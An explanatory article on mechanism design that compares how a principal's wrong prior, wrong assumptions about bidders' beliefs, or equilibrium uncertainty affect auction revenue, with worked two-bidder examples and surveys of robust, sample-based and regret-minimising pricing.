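# Choosing a mechanism when unsure of agents' preferences or of their beliefs about one another

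## What a mechanism is, and what its designer is assumed to know

Mechanism design is the branch of economics and game theory that studies how to write rules for other people. For example, an auctioneer picks an auction format, an employer writes a contract, and a constitutional convention chooses a voting procedure. Economists call the rule-writer the principal and the people who act under the rules the agents. The principal cares about the outcome, but the agents privately hold information needed to choose it well. They know what they want, have beliefs about what the other agents want, and act on both in their own interest. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns the agents' messages (bids, votes, reports) into an outcome and payments.

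A principal normally chooses a mechanism using a model of what the agents probably want and what they believe about one another. Either part of the model can be wrong while the other is right. In 1972 Leonid Hurwicz, one of the field's founders, asked how an organiser with only partial knowledge of the environment should choose. He suggested maximising expected value if a probability distribution is available, and otherwise adopting some rule such as preparing for the worst case. According to Brooks's lecture *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design* (2026), economists quickly took up the expected-value approach but largely ignored the worst-case approach until the 2000s.

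### One object, two bidders

In a simple example, a seller, called the principal, offers one painting to two bidders, Ana and Ben. The seller has no use for the painting. Ana would pay at most v for it and Ben at most w, and each knows only their own number. If Ana wins and pays p, she gains v − p; if she loses and pays nothing, she gains zero. Both bidders are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average gain.

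The seller does not know v or w but has a prior, a probability distribution over the agents' preferences. In the running example, the two values are independent and each is uniform between 0 and 1, so there is a 30% chance that Ana's value is below 0.3. F(v) is the probability that a value is v or less, and f(v) is the density at v. In the uniform case, F(v) = v and f(v) = 1.

Ana also has beliefs about Ben. Since John Harsanyi's 1967 articles, game theorists have called all of an agent's private information the agent's type. A type has two parts, the payoff type (what the agent wants) and the belief type (what the agent believes about the others). An information structure is a full description of what each agent knows and believes, including beliefs about others' beliefs. Most models also make the strong simplifying assumption of a common prior, meaning that the principal and agents all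 hold the same distribution and every belief follows from it. Vickrey (1961), in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, the paper that began the game-theoretic study of auctions, compared this to a parlour game in which each player draws a value from a deck and everybody knows what cards are in the deck. Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, also assumed a common prior, so each bidder assesses a rival's value exactly as the seller does.

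With a common prior and independent values, each agent has only one possible belief type. Ana thinks Ben's value is uniform between 0 and 1 whether her own is 0.1 or 0.9, so the seller needs to find out only her value.

### What it takes for agents to tell the truth

Suppose the seller asks both bidders for their values, after announcing what will happen for each pair of answers. Let q(r, s) be the probability that Ana gets the painting, and x(r, s) the amount she pays, when she reports r and Ben reports s. Ana can lie, so the seller has to choose q and x to make lying unprofitable. Economists use three standards for whether a mechanism does this, and the differences between them will be important later.

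A mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible if truthful reporting is best on average, given the agent's beliefs and the others' truthfulness. For Ana:

E( v·q(v, w) − x(v, w) ) ≥ E( v·q(r, w) − x(r, w) ), for every v and r.

The average E runs over Ben's value w, weighted by what Ana believes about it. Change her beliefs and the inequality may fail.

A mechanism is dominant-strategy incentive compatible if truthful reporting is best whatever the others report, honest or not:

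v·q(v, s) − x(v, s) ≥ v·q(r, s) − x(r, s), for every v, r and s.

There is no average here and so no belief.

Ex post incentive compatibility is for cases in which Ben knows something that bears on what the painting is worth to Ana. Myerson's illustration is a bidder who may know whether the picture is an old master or a copy. Let u(v, w) be its worth to Ana when her private information is v and Ben's is w. Truthful reporting must then be best at every profile of payoff types, if the others are truthful:

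u(v, w)·q(v, w) − x(v, w) ≥ u(v, w)·q(r, w) − x(r, w), for every v, w and r.

The ex post condition has to assume that Ben reports honestly, because the seller's decision depends on Ben's report, while the painting's worth to Ana depends on what Ben actually knows. If Ana's value is purely her own, so that u(v, w) = v, the assumption makes no difference. Any report Ben might make is then the honest report of some type, so the ex post and dominant-strategy conditions coincide. A mechanism that meets the ex post condition also meets the Bayesian one, whatever Ana believes about Ben's payoff type, because an inequality that holds at every w also holds on any average over w.

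The seller also cannot force anyone to take part. The participation constraint requires that an agent expect to do at least as well by taking part as by staying out, which here means E( v·q(v, w) − x(v, w) ) ≥ 0 for every v. A stricter version requires v·q(v, w) − x(v, w) ≥ 0 for every v and w, so that Ana never regrets taking part.

The revelation principle lets a designer consider only mechanisms in which agents report their types. For any mechanism and any equilibrium of it, there is such a mechanism in which honesty is an equilibrium and everyone gets the same outcome. The principal asks for each agent's type and then plays, on the agent's behalf, the strategy an agent of that type would have used in the original game. If an agent could gain by lying to the principal, that agent could also have gained by changing strategy in the original game, so the original strategies would not have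 been an equilibrium.

### First-price and second-price auctions

In a first-price sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one bid in secret, and the highest bidder wins and pays their bid. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder also wins but pays the second-highest bid.

Bidding one's value is a dominant strategy in the second-price auction. Take Ana with a value of 0.6. If she bids 0.5 instead, this changes the result only when Ben's bid falls between 0.5 and 0.6, and then she misses a painting she could have had for, say, 0.55. If she bids 0.7, the result changes only when Ben bids between 0.6 and 0.7, and then she pays perhaps 0.65 for something worth 0.6 to her. In every other case her own bid has no effect on whether she wins or on what she pays. She has no need to think about Ben at all, and Vickrey counted this among the chief advantages of the format: each bidder can stick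 to working out what the object is worth in their own hands. (Vickrey also saw weaknesses. The argument fails if bidders collude, and a dishonest seller could slip in a fake bid just under the top one.)

In the first-price auction, Ana would gain nothing by bidding her full value of 0.6, so she bids less, and how much less depends on what she expects Ben to bid. Suppose she believes that his value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and that he bids half of it. A bid of b then wins with probability 2b, so her expected gain is 2b(v − b), where v is her value, and her best bid is v/2. If Ben believes the same about her, his best bid is also half his value, so the two strategies are an equilibrium. Vickrey showed that with N bidders whose values are uniformly distributed, each bids (N − 1)/N of their value in equilibrium.

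With everything else unchanged, Ana might think high values are more likely for Ben, with probability y² that his value is below y, and still expect him to bid half his value. If her own value is 0.6, her best bid in the first-price auction then rises from 0.3 to 0.4, or from half her value to two-thirds of it. In the second-price auction, the same change in belief would not affect her bid.

With the original uniform beliefs, both auctions earn the seller 1/3 on average. In the second-price auction, the winner pays the lower of the two uniform values, which averages 1/3. The higher value averages 2/3, and the first-price winner pays half of it.

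### Myerson's optimal auction

The revenue equivalence theorem explains the tie. In a truthful mechanism, a bidder of value v wins with some probability Q(v). A bidder with a slightly higher value, v + e, could claim to have v. They would then win just as often and pay just as much as a bidder of value v, but gain e more from each win. So the gain that the seller must leave a bidder grows with v at the rate Q(v), whatever form the payments take. Expected revenue therefore depends only on who gets the object in each case and how much the lowest type gains.

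The same reasoning yields the best auction. If the seller lets a bidder of value v win a little more often, all bidders with higher values gain as well, since any of them could imitate v. The probability of a higher value is 1 − F(v), against a density f(v) at v itself. So what the seller can collect, on balance, by selling to a bidder of value v is not v but the virtual value

v − (1 − F(v))/f(v).

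Expected revenue equals the expected virtual value of the winner. The seller should therefore sell to the bidder with the highest virtual value, and keep the object if no virtual value exceeds the seller's own valuation (Myerson 1981). This rule works directly when virtual value rises with v, which Myerson calls the regular case. Otherwise, the seller treats all values within certain ranges alike. Klemperer (1999), in *Auction Theory*, recommends Jeremy Bulow and John Roberts's interpretation of virtual value as a monopolist's marginal revenue. On this reading, the seller should stop selling where marginal revenue falls below the value of keeping the object.

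For uniform values the virtual value is v − (1 − v)/1 = 2v − 1. It rises with v and turns positive at 1/2, so the optimal auction is a second-price auction with a reserve price, the lowest price at which the seller will sell, of 1/2. If only one bidder clears the reserve, that bidder pays 1/2. The gain over an auction with no reserve comes from three cases, which Kesselheim and Heuser (2026), in *Algorithmic Game Theory*, set out in an exercise for their students:

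| Values | Probability | Average price, no reserve | Average price, reserve 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both below 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/6 | no sale |
| One below, one above | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Both above 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Weighting each price by its probability gives expected revenue of 1/24 + 1/8 + 1/6 = 1/3 without the reserve and 0 + 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12 with it, a quarter more. But the reserve also lowers the bidders' combined expected gain from 1/3 to 1/6, and one time in four it leaves the painting with a seller who has no use for it.

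The optimal reserve is the same for any number of bidders with uniformly distributed values. With Ana alone, the seller does best to post a price of 1/2, which she accepts half the time, for an average revenue of 1/4. A first-price auction with a reserve of 1/2 also earns an average of 5/12 from two bidders, by revenue equivalence, if they bid as the theory predicts.

The seller's prior determines who wins as well as the reserve. Suppose the seller thinks Ben's value w is uniform between 0 and 2, while Ana's is still uniform between 0 and 1. Ben's virtual value is then 2w − 2. If Ana's value is 0.8 and Ben's is 1.2, her virtual value is 0.6 and his is 0.4, so the optimal auction gives her the painting although he values it more. This handicap discourages Ben from pretending to have a low value, but the seller derives it from a guess about him. Myerson acknowledged this, warning that "garbage-in,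 garbage-out" applies here as it does in all operations research.

All of this rests on independent values; with correlated values the optimal mechanism can look very different.

### Choosing without a single prior

Myerson's seller maximises an average, which requires a single probability distribution. The survey *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting* (Carroll, 2018) describes newer work in which at least some of the principal's uncertainty has no probabilities attached. Four terms from the survey recur below, and one example illustrates them all. A seller can post a price of 0.4 or 1 to a single buyer. She considers two distributions of the buyer's value possible, one with all its probability on 0.4 and the other with all its probability on 1.

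The ambiguity set is the set of distributions or beliefs that the principal considers possible. In this example it contains two distributions, "0.4 for sure" and "1 for sure". A mechanism's guarantee is its lowest expected payoff to the principal over that set. The low price guarantees 0.4, because the buyer accepts it in either case, and the high price guarantees 0. The maxmin rule picks the mechanism with the highest guarantee, so a maxmin seller posts 0.4. Regret is the gap between what the principal gets and what the best mechanism for the true situation would have given. The low price has a maximum regret of 0.6, which occurs if the value is 1, and the high price has a maximum regret of 0.4, which occurs if the value is 0.4.

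A seller who chooses between these two prices to minimize the largest possible regret therefore posts 1, the opposite of the maxmin choice. A seller who maximizes expected revenue posts 1 if the probability of the high value exceeds 0.4, but needs some basis for that probability.

An ambiguity set can describe uncertainty about what agents know and believe, rather than about their values. Brooks and Du (2025), in *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design*, hold fixed what the principal knows about preferences and take the worst case over information structures and equilibria.

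### Wilson's complaint

Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In the standard auction model, the common knowledge includes the rules, the uniform distribution of values, their independence, and the fact that each bidder uses that distribution to form beliefs about the other's value.

Robert Wilson, the Stanford economist who had suggested the optimal-auction problem to Myerson, came to think this was far too much to assume. Wilson was trying to explain why ordinary market procedures are so widespread. The rules of a double auction, in which buyers post bids and sellers post asking prices, do not depend on anyone's probabilities, but the theoretically best mechanism does. Wilson could show that the ordinary procedure matched the best one when there were enough traders, but only under conditions that Wilson (2020) later called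 "disappointingly strong" in *Strategic Analysis of Auctions*.

Wilson made this complaint in 1987, in his chapter *Game-theoretic analyses of trading processes*. In the passage that Brooks reproduces, Wilson accepts that game theorists can treat trading rules as common knowledge, since the rules presumably are, but he objects when they treat "one player's probability assessment about another's preferences or information" the same way. He expected progress to come from gradually reducing what theorists assume to be common knowledge.

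In the example of Ana and Ben, the complaint applies to two assumptions that the model combines. A seller who sets a reserve of 1/2 relies on the uniform distribution being right, though in a second-price auction neither bidder needs to know it. A seller who runs a first-price auction and counts on revenue of 5/12 also relies on Ana and Ben both believing that values follow that distribution, and on each expecting the other to bid accordingly.

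## Two ways the principal's model can be wrong

Writing out the seller's problem in full separates these two assumptions. Suppose for simplicity that values come from a finite list. Let p(v, w) be the probability the seller gives to Ana having value v and Ben having value w. Let b_A(w | v) be the probability Ana gives to Ben having value w when her own value is v, and let b_B(v | w) be Ben's belief about her. The seller chooses who wins (q_A and q_B) and what each bidder pays (x_A and x_B) to maximise

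Σ p(v, w)·( x_A(v, w) + x_B(v, w) ), summed over all v and w,

subject to two conditions for Ana, in which the sums run over w, and the same two for Ben:

Σ b_A(w | v)·( v·q_A(v, w) − x_A(v, w) ) ≥ Σ b_A(w | v)·( v·q_A(r, w) − x_A(r, w) ), for every v and r,

Σ b_A(w | v)·( v·q_A(v, w) − x_A(v, w) ) ≥ 0, for every v.

The constraints are the Bayesian truth-telling condition and the participation constraint from before. The distribution p appears only in the objective, where it weights the payments to the seller, while the beliefs b_A and b_B appear only in the constraints, which determine whether Ana and Ben take part and tell the truth. *Foundations of Dominant Strategy Mechanisms* (Chung and Ely, 2004) sets up the problem this way. Its seller may trust her estimate of p, perhaps because she has data from similar auctions, but she has no reliable information about the bidders' beliefs, which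 nobody observes directly.

A common prior forces the two objects to agree. Ana's belief must then be the seller's own distribution, conditional on Ana's value:

b_A(w | v) = p(v, w) / Σ p(v, w′), summed over w′.

Without that assumption, the seller's beliefs can differ from the bidders'. In an example from Chung and Ely, the seller thinks that when the first bidder's value is 4, the other bidder's value is equally likely to be 5 or 11. That first bidder puts the chance of 11 at only 2/5. The seller can consistently hold one belief about how often values occur and another about what a bidder thinks.

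Agents' beliefs about one another do not affect the constraints if the mechanism is dominant-strategy incentive compatible, or if there is only one agent, since that agent has no one to hold beliefs about. In *Robust Contract Design*, Pavan considers a buyer facing one supplier whose cost is private. The supplier will accept and report its cost truthfully in the same set of mechanisms whatever the distribution of costs. The distribution only affects how the buyer ranks those mechanisms.

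Prior misspecification means the principal's p is wrong. Belief misspecification means the agents' beliefs differ from the b_A and b_B the principal assumed. *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (2020) lists the same two objections to the common prior, that a real designer probably doesn't know the distribution and that, even if the designer does, the participants may not.

### A first-price auction with the wrong beliefs

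Suppose Ana and Ben each believe that the other's value is at most y with probability y^a. If a = 1, this is the uniform distribution. A higher a means that each expects a stronger rival. Ana's value is v, and she expects Ben to bid some fraction c of his value. A bid of z wins with probability (z/c)^a, so her expected gain is

(v − z)·(z/c)^a.

Setting the derivative with respect to z to zero gives a(v − z) = z, so her best bid is

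z = av/(a + 1).

The best bid does not depend on the fraction c, so if both bidders hold this belief and know that they both do, it is an equilibrium for each to bid a/(a + 1) of their value.

Now suppose the values are in fact uniform between 0 and 1. The higher of the two is 2/3 on average, and the seller collects a fraction a/(a + 1) of it. Average revenue is 4/9 if a = 2, 1/3 if a = 1 and 2/9 if a = 1/2. The second-price auction earns 1/3 on average in all three cases. A seller who expects 1/3 from a first-price auction could therefore earn a third less or a third more, even with correct beliefs about what people will pay for paintings.

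The same formula gives the revenue for every combination of errors. In the table, the seller always assumes that values are uniform and that both bidders believe they are. Where the true distribution or the bidders' beliefs differ from this assumption, the distribution y² replaces the uniform one, making high values more common.

| Seller's error | True distribution | Bidders' beliefs | First-price revenue | Second-price revenue |
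|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | uniform | uniform | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Prior only | y² | uniform | 2/5 | 8/15 |
| Beliefs only | uniform | y² | 4/9 | 1/3 |
| Both | y² | y² | 8/15 | 8/15 |

When only the prior is wrong, first-price bidders still bid half their values, as the seller expected, but the higher value now averages 4/5. The second-price auction earns more here because its price rises with the losing bidder's value, while first-price bidders keep shading their bids as if their rivals were weak. When the seller is wrong about both the prior and the bidders' beliefs, the two formats tie again because the bidders' beliefs match the true distribution, as revenue equivalence requires.

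### How each error reaches revenue

If the mechanism and the agents' behaviour are fixed, average revenue is a sum of payments weighted by their probabilities, so it changes in proportion to the error in those probabilities. For example, a second-price auction earns 1/3 on average when bidders' values are uniform and 8/15 when they follow the distribution y². If one auction in ten is of the second kind, average revenue is about 0.353. The principal's possible error also depends on the size of the payments. *On the Robustness of Mechanism Design under Total Variation Distance* (2023) considers payments between −H and H. With payments in that range, a principal who has misplaced a probability of δ can be wrong about the average payment from one agent by at most 2Hδ.

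An error about agents' beliefs has no such limit, because it can lead the principal to mispredict what they do. In the first-price auction, bids change smoothly with beliefs, but many optimal mechanisms leave some agents exactly indifferent between telling the truth and telling a particular lie, so a slight change in belief can make them lie. The auction that Myerson built for correlated values of 10 and 100, which a later section analyzes, may have this problem.

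A bidder who underestimates a rival's value can still bid too much. Gagnon-Bartsch, Pagnozzi and Rosato (2021), in *Projection of Private Values in Auctions*, model bidders who think other people's tastes are closer to their own than they are, a bias that psychologists have documented since the 1970s. A bidder with value t takes a rival with value s to have value αt + (1 − α)s, where α measures the strength of the bias. Suppose α = 1/2 and Ana's value is 0.2. She then thinks Ben's value is uniform between 0.1 and 0.6, with an average of 0.35, when the true average is 0.5. Her bid depends on what she expects Ben's value to be when it is lower than hers. She thinks it then lies between 0.1 and 0.2, so she bids the average, 0.15, where an unbiased bidder would bid 0.10.

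In the uniform example, every biased bidder bids (1 + α)/2 of their value, and first-price revenue rises from 1/3 to (1 + α)/3. Second-price revenue stays at 1/3. The best reserve price doesn't change in the second-price auction, but in the first-price auction it falls as the bias grows, because the seller has less reason to exclude bidders with low values when bidders already bid aggressively. Overbidding in first-price auctions is common in laboratory experiments, but risk aversion and other factors could also explain it, so the experiments don't show that bidders' beliefs are wrong in this way.

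*Payment Design under Belief Disagreement* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) illustrates how large the effect could be by simulating a market of four bidders, using 1,000 eBay auctions of US coin sets to set the price scale. The simulated bidders overestimated how similar their rivals were. With the strongest such bias tried, a first-price auction with the best reserve earned between $21.05 and $21.19, against $16.87 for the best second-price auction. Lu and Zhang assumed this bias and did not measure it in the eBay bidders.

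Lu and Zhang's model also differs from that of Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues in how bidders expect their rivals to bid. In the taste-projection model, each bidder thinks that everybody shares their view of how values are distributed, and bids as they would in equilibrium if that were true. Lu and Zhang's bidders have wrong beliefs about rivals' values but correctly foresee how a rival with any given value will bid. With the same bias of α = 1/2 in the uniform example, bidders bid 3/4 of their values under the first assumption and 2/3 under the second, for revenue of 1/2 or 4/9. So a seller who knew what Ana believed about Ben's value would still need to know how she expected him to bid given that value.

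The second-price auction is immune to bidders' beliefs about one another only when values are private. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues imagine bidders for an apartment that needs maintenance work of uncertain cost, about which each bidder has some information. One bidder drops out early. A rival who dislikes the neighbourhood attributes this to taste, while one who loves it suspects that the repairs will be expensive. Because the two now estimate the cost of repairs differently, the wrong person may win, even in a second-price or an open ascending auction.

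How much the principal needs to know also depends on the goal. With private values, a seller who only wants the painting to go to whoever values it most can run a second-price auction without a reserve, and needs to know neither p nor the bidders' beliefs. *Mechanism Design with Information Leakage* (2025) reports that, when information can leak from a mechanism, the principal can similarly secure efficiency without knowing how beliefs are misspecified, but needs those details to maximise revenue.

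### Whose mistake it is

Belief misspecification means that the principal is wrong about the agents' beliefs, which is different from the agents being wrong themselves. In Lu and Zhang's model, bidders are wrong about their rivals. The seller knows both the true frequencies and the bidders' mistaken beliefs and designs payments accordingly, so the seller's model is not misspecified.

The seller can also have the right p but be wrong about what the bidders know. Suppose values are uniformly distributed, as the seller believes, but Ana has learned from a friend that Ben's value is 0.4. Ben doesn't know she has learned this, so he bids 0.2 as usual. If Ana's value is 0.8, she bids just above 0.2 instead of 0.4, and the seller gets about half the price they expected.

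In practice the two errors often occur together. A seller who estimates values from old first-price auctions has to infer them from the bids. A bid of 0.3 came from a bidder with value 0.6 if bidders believed values were uniform, and from one with value 0.45 if they believed the distribution function was y². A wrong assumption about beliefs therefore produces a wrong estimate of the value distribution p. Chung and Ely's seller, who trusts only the data on values, has better reason to trust them if they come from second-price auctions.

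If Ana and Ben share the correct prior p and every pair of values is possible, a seller who is wrong about p must also be wrong about at least one bidder's beliefs. Ana's belief when her value is v fixes the ratio of p(v, w) to p(v, w′), and Ben's belief when his value is w fixes the ratio of p(v, w) to p(v′, w). Chaining such ratios connects any pair of values to any other, so the two bidders' beliefs together determine p. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, reaches this conclusion wherever at least two agents have at least two possible types each.

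### A wrong list of types

So far, an error about preferences has meant assigning the wrong frequencies to a correct list of possible values. If the list itself is wrong, errors no longer divide neatly into those that affect the objective and those that affect the constraints.

Suppose a gallery sells a painting, which can be repainted on demand, and prints of it. Neither costs the gallery anything to produce, and each buyer wants only one or the other. The gallery believes that a fifth of buyers are collectors, who value the painting at 1 and a print at 0.5, and that the rest are tourists, who value either at 0.2. The best menu prices the print at 0.2 and the painting at 0.7. A collector gains 0.3 either way and, being indifferent, takes the painting. Average revenue per buyer is 0.30.

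Suppose that collectors actually value the painting at 0.99. They gain 0.29 from the painting and 0.30 from the print, so they all buy prints, and revenue drops to 0.20. An error of 0.001 would reduce revenue just as much. The gallery has the proportions of collectors and tourists right, but its truth-telling constraint assumes that collectors value the painting slightly more than they do.

Madarász and Prat (2010), in *Screening with an Approximate Type Space*, study this problem for a seller who knows that the list is only approximate and knows roughly how far off it might be. Acting as if the model were correct is not safe, so they propose keeping the menu but discounting each item in proportion to the profit on it. In the gallery, a 3% discount brings the print to 0.194 and the painting to 0.679. Collectors now gain 0.306 from the print and 0.311 from the painting, so they go back to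 the painting, and revenue recovers to about 0.291. Taking the same amount off both prices would not have worked, since collectors would still have preferred the print.

In the simplest pricing problems, a finer list of types would also help, because a buyer who deviates picks the next item on the menu, which is nearly the same when the list is fine. But when buyers are close to switching to a much less profitable item, even slight misspecification can cause "large and non-vanishing losses", according to the published version, *Sellers with misspecified models* (Madarász and Prat, 2017). The error is about preferences, but it causes losses through buyers' behaviour, as an error about beliefs does.

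### Which equilibrium the agents play

The principal can also be right about p and about the agents' beliefs about each other's types, and still be unable to predict what will happen. Whitmeyer gives an example with two agents, each of whom is independently type 0 or type 1 with equal probability. Each agent reports a type, and the pair of reports is the outcome. Each agent gets 0 if both tell the truth or both lie, and −1 if only one of them lies. Honesty is an equilibrium, but so is lying, since an agent who expects the other to lie loses by being honest. If the principal gets 1 when both are honest and 0 when both lie, the principal's payoff depends on which equilibrium the agents play.

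The revelation principle guarantees only that honesty is *an* equilibrium, and there may be others. Whitmeyer proves that a principal can rely on the principle in every environment only if she assumes that agents play the equilibrium she likes best. Some researchers have been reluctant to assume that. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) compares mechanism design with a parallel Soviet and Russian tradition that defines two measures of a mechanism, its value in the best equilibrium and in the worst, and uses the best by default.

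When values are private, types are independent and payments are unrestricted, the principal can use payments to remove doubt about which equilibrium the agents will play. Whitmeyer adds payments between agents that average zero for any agent whose counterparts are honest, then scales them up until honesty is the only equilibrium, at almost no cost to the principal. But the payments average zero only under the probabilities the principal assumed. If an agent's beliefs differ slightly from those, scaling up the payments also scales up the discrepancy, so removing doubt about the equilibrium leaves the principal more exposed to errors about beliefs.

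Brooks's 2026 lecture sorts robust mechanism design by what the worst case ranges over: information, fundamentals (the facts that determine preferences) or equilibrium. The doubts above fit this division as follows.

| What the principal doubts | Where it enters her problem | Brooks's category |
|---|---|---|
| How often each preference occurs | Objective | Fundamentals |
| Which preferences are possible | Objective and constraints | Fundamentals |
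| What agents believe about one another | Constraints | Information |
| Which equilibrium agents play | Prediction of behaviour, given both | Equilibrium |

An unknown common prior belongs under both fundamentals and information.

Researchers usually vary one or two of the distribution of preferences, the agents' information or beliefs, and the equilibrium, and hold the rest fixed, so "robust" means different things in different papers. Chung and Ely let beliefs vary, including beliefs that no common prior could produce, but they fix the distribution of values and assume that agents play an equilibrium favourable to the seller. Brooks and Du vary both information and equilibrium but consider only information structures with a common prior. According to Brooks, large literatures in economics and computer science vary the distribution of preferences while holding information and equilibrium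 fixed.

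## When the distribution of preferences is in doubt

When values are private and the mechanism is dominant-strategy incentive compatible, a seller with a wrong prior still gets honest bids, but the error affects the reserve price and therefore the revenue.

In the running example, the seller believes that values are uniform between 0 and 1, sets a reserve of 1/2 and expects revenue of 5/12. If values are in fact uniform between 0 and 1/2, neither bidder reaches the reserve and the seller earns nothing. A second-price auction with no reserve would have earned 1/6 on average, and one with the optimal reserve of 1/4 would have earned 5/24.

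An error in the other direction costs much less. If values really run from 0 to 2, the best reserve is 1, which earns 5/6. The seller's reserve of 1/2 earns 3/4, only a tenth less. In general, when values are uniform between 0 and b, a reserve r no higher than b earns

b/3 + r²/b − 4r³/(3b²).

The first term is the revenue of the plain auction, so a reserve raises revenue only if it is below 3b/4. A reserve of 1/2 therefore earns more than no reserve when b is above 2/3, and a seller who is unsure of b has reason to err on the low side.

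### Another bidder instead of a reserve

A seller can also avoid guessing the distribution by finding one more bidder. Bulow and Klemperer (1996) proved in *Auctions Versus Negotiations* that an auction with N + 1 bidders and no reserve brings in more on average than the optimal mechanism for N bidders. Their result assumes that bidders draw their values independently from the same distribution, that virtual value rises with value, and that each bidder values the object at least as much as the seller does. In the uniform example, selling to Ana alone at the best price brings in 1/4, while auctioning to Ana and Ben without a reserve brings in 1/3. With the best reserve, Ana and Ben bring in 5/12, while three such bidders without a reserve bring in 1/2.

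The auction with Ben does not earn more than the fixed price in every case. If Ana's value is above 1/2, the fixed price earns 1/2 and the auction earns only 11/24 on average. The proof therefore compares overall averages, using virtual values. Facing Ana alone, the optimal seller earns the average of max(A, 0), where A is her virtual value. The auction without a reserve earns the average of max(A, B), where B is Ben's virtual value, because the bidder with the higher value also has the higher virtual value. B averages exactly zero, because what a price earns equals the total virtual value of the buyers who accept it, and a price of zero would always sell to Ben and earn nothing. So whatever A is, the average of max(A, B) is at least max(A, 0), and the auction earns at least as much on average as the optimal sale to Ana alone.

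The theorem also limits what a seller loses by running a plain auction with the bidders already present. A seller with n − 1 bidders could imitate the best n-bidder auction by drawing the missing bidder's value at random from the distribution, and would collect (n − 1)/n of that auction's revenue from the real bidders. The plain auction with n bidders earns at least as much as the best auction with n − 1, so it earns at least (n − 1)/n of the n-bidder optimum. To run it, the seller needs to know nothing about the distribution beyond the assumptions just listed. With Ana and Ben as the bidders, the plain auction earns at least half the optimum, and four-fifths of it if their values are uniform.

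Lecture notes from Brown University give an example of why those assumptions matter. One bidder's value lies between K and K + 1, for some very large K, and all the rivals' values are close to zero. The plain auction earns almost nothing, even with another weak rival added, while a price of K would earn K.

Bulow and Klemperer also leave open where the extra bidder comes from. *Does a Seller Really Want Another Bidder?* objects that when bidders choose whether to compete, another bidder's decision to enter is already informative about expected revenue. Bulow and Klemperer acknowledge in a footnote that the auction format can raise or lower entry. If bidding is costly and bidders decide whether to enter before they learn their values, a reserve may keep some away. If they arrive one after another, a reserve may attract more of them by making it harder for an early bidder to deter the rest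 with a preemptive bid.

### Prices taken from data

Suppose that Ben is a past customer instead of a bidder, and that the seller knows only what he was willing to pay. The seller offers the painting to Ana at that price. In a second-price auction between the two, Ana would pay the same price on the same occasions. By symmetry, half of the auction's revenue comes from her, and by Bulow and Klemperer's theorem the auction earns at least as much as the best price would earn from Ana alone. Using a single past customer's value as the price therefore earns at least half as much as the best price, under the same assumptions. For uniform values it earns 1/6, two-thirds of the optimal 1/4.

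Dhangwatnotai, Roughgarden and Yan (2015), in *Revenue maximization with a single sample*, used this idea to build a mechanism that needs no past customers. It sets aside one participant at random and uses that participant's bid as a reserve for the others. For a single painting this adds nothing, because rivals' bids set the price anyway. It helps when bidders do not compete, as when a gallery can make a print for everyone who wants one. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, the standard generalisation of the second-price auction, charges each buyer for the loss their presence causes others. With prints for everyone, that loss is zero, so the mechanism earns no revenue. With the reserve added, it earns a fixed share of the optimum under fairly general assumptions, whatever the distribution.

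A seller with many samples can earn far more than half of the best possible revenue. Huang, Mansour and Roughgarden, in *Making the most of your samples*, worked out how many samples a seller needs to come within a fraction ε of the best revenue from one buyer. Their sharpest result is for distributions with a monotone hazard rate, meaning that f(v)/(1 − F(v)) never falls as v rises. This condition excludes distributions with long tails of rare, very high values. Under this condition, the number of samples needed grows as (1/ε)^(3/2), so cutting the shortfall from 10% to 1% takes about 32 times as much data.

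That is less data than the seller would need to estimate the revenue from a single given price to the same accuracy, which takes a number of samples that grows as 1/ε². Choosing a good price takes less data because, to compare two nearby prices, the seller only has to know how many buyers have values between them.

A seller needs more data when bidders' values come from different distributions. Cole and Roughgarden (2015) showed in *The Sample Complexity of Revenue Maximization* that the number of samples needed from each bidder's distribution for a near-optimal auction grows polynomially with the number of bidders and 1/ε. A seller who wants to treat the bidder worth K differently from the others therefore needs a lot of data on each of them. *Sample Complexity of Posted Pricing for a Single Item* later determined, up to logarithmic factors, how much data a seller needs to post near-optimal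 prices to several buyers, whether their values are independent or correlated. All these results assume that the samples are true values, so bids from past first-price auctions cannot be used in their place.

### A random price when there are no data

For a new product, or a painting unlike any sold before, the seller may know only the range of the buyer's possible values. The maxmin rule doesn't help if that range is 0 to 1, because the value might always be 0 and no price would then guarantee any revenue. In *Pricing without Priors*, Bergemann and Schlag (2008) instead minimised regret, which here is the difference between the buyer's value and what the seller collects.

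The seller's regret from a fixed price p is largest in two cases. A buyer who values the good at just under p doesn't buy, and the regret is almost p. A buyer with the highest possible value, 1, pays p, and the regret is 1 − p. The best fixed price is therefore 1/2, with a maximum regret of 1/2. Bergemann and Schlag's seller draws the price at random, with density 1/p on the interval from 1/e (about 0.37) to 1. If the buyer's value v is above 1/e, expected revenue is the integral of p · (1/p) from 1/e to v, which is v − 1/e, so the expected regret is 1/e. If v is below 1/e, the buyer never buys and the regret is v. Randomising therefore cuts the maximum regret from 0.50 to about 0.37.

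No pricing rule has a lower maximum regret. Suppose the buyer's value is at least p with probability 1/(ep), for each p between 1/e and 1, so that it is 1 with probability 1/e. Every price in that interval earns 1/e on average, and the value averages 2/e, so average regret is at least 1/e under any pricing rule. Economists call this an equal-revenue distribution, and it is often the worst case in this literature because no price in the interval earns the seller more than another.

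*Auctioning Multiple Goods without Priors* (Zhang, 2022) extends the solution to several bidders and several goods. The seller runs a separate second-price auction for each good, with random reserves. In the worst case for a single painting, Ana's value follows the equal-revenue distribution and Ben's is always zero, so the seller faces the same pricing problem as with one buyer.

If Ana and Ben must draw independently from the same distribution, that worst case disappears. If the seller also knows a lowest possible value, the second-price format may no longer be best. In *Robust Auction Design with Support Information*, Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes (2025) studied sellers who know only that values lie between a and b. When a is small relative to b, a random reserve minimises the largest regret. When a is close to b, refusing to sell is too risky, so they replaced the reserve with a threshold.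 The highest bidder wins if their bid reaches the threshold. Otherwise, the seller sells the object to a randomly chosen bidder at price a.

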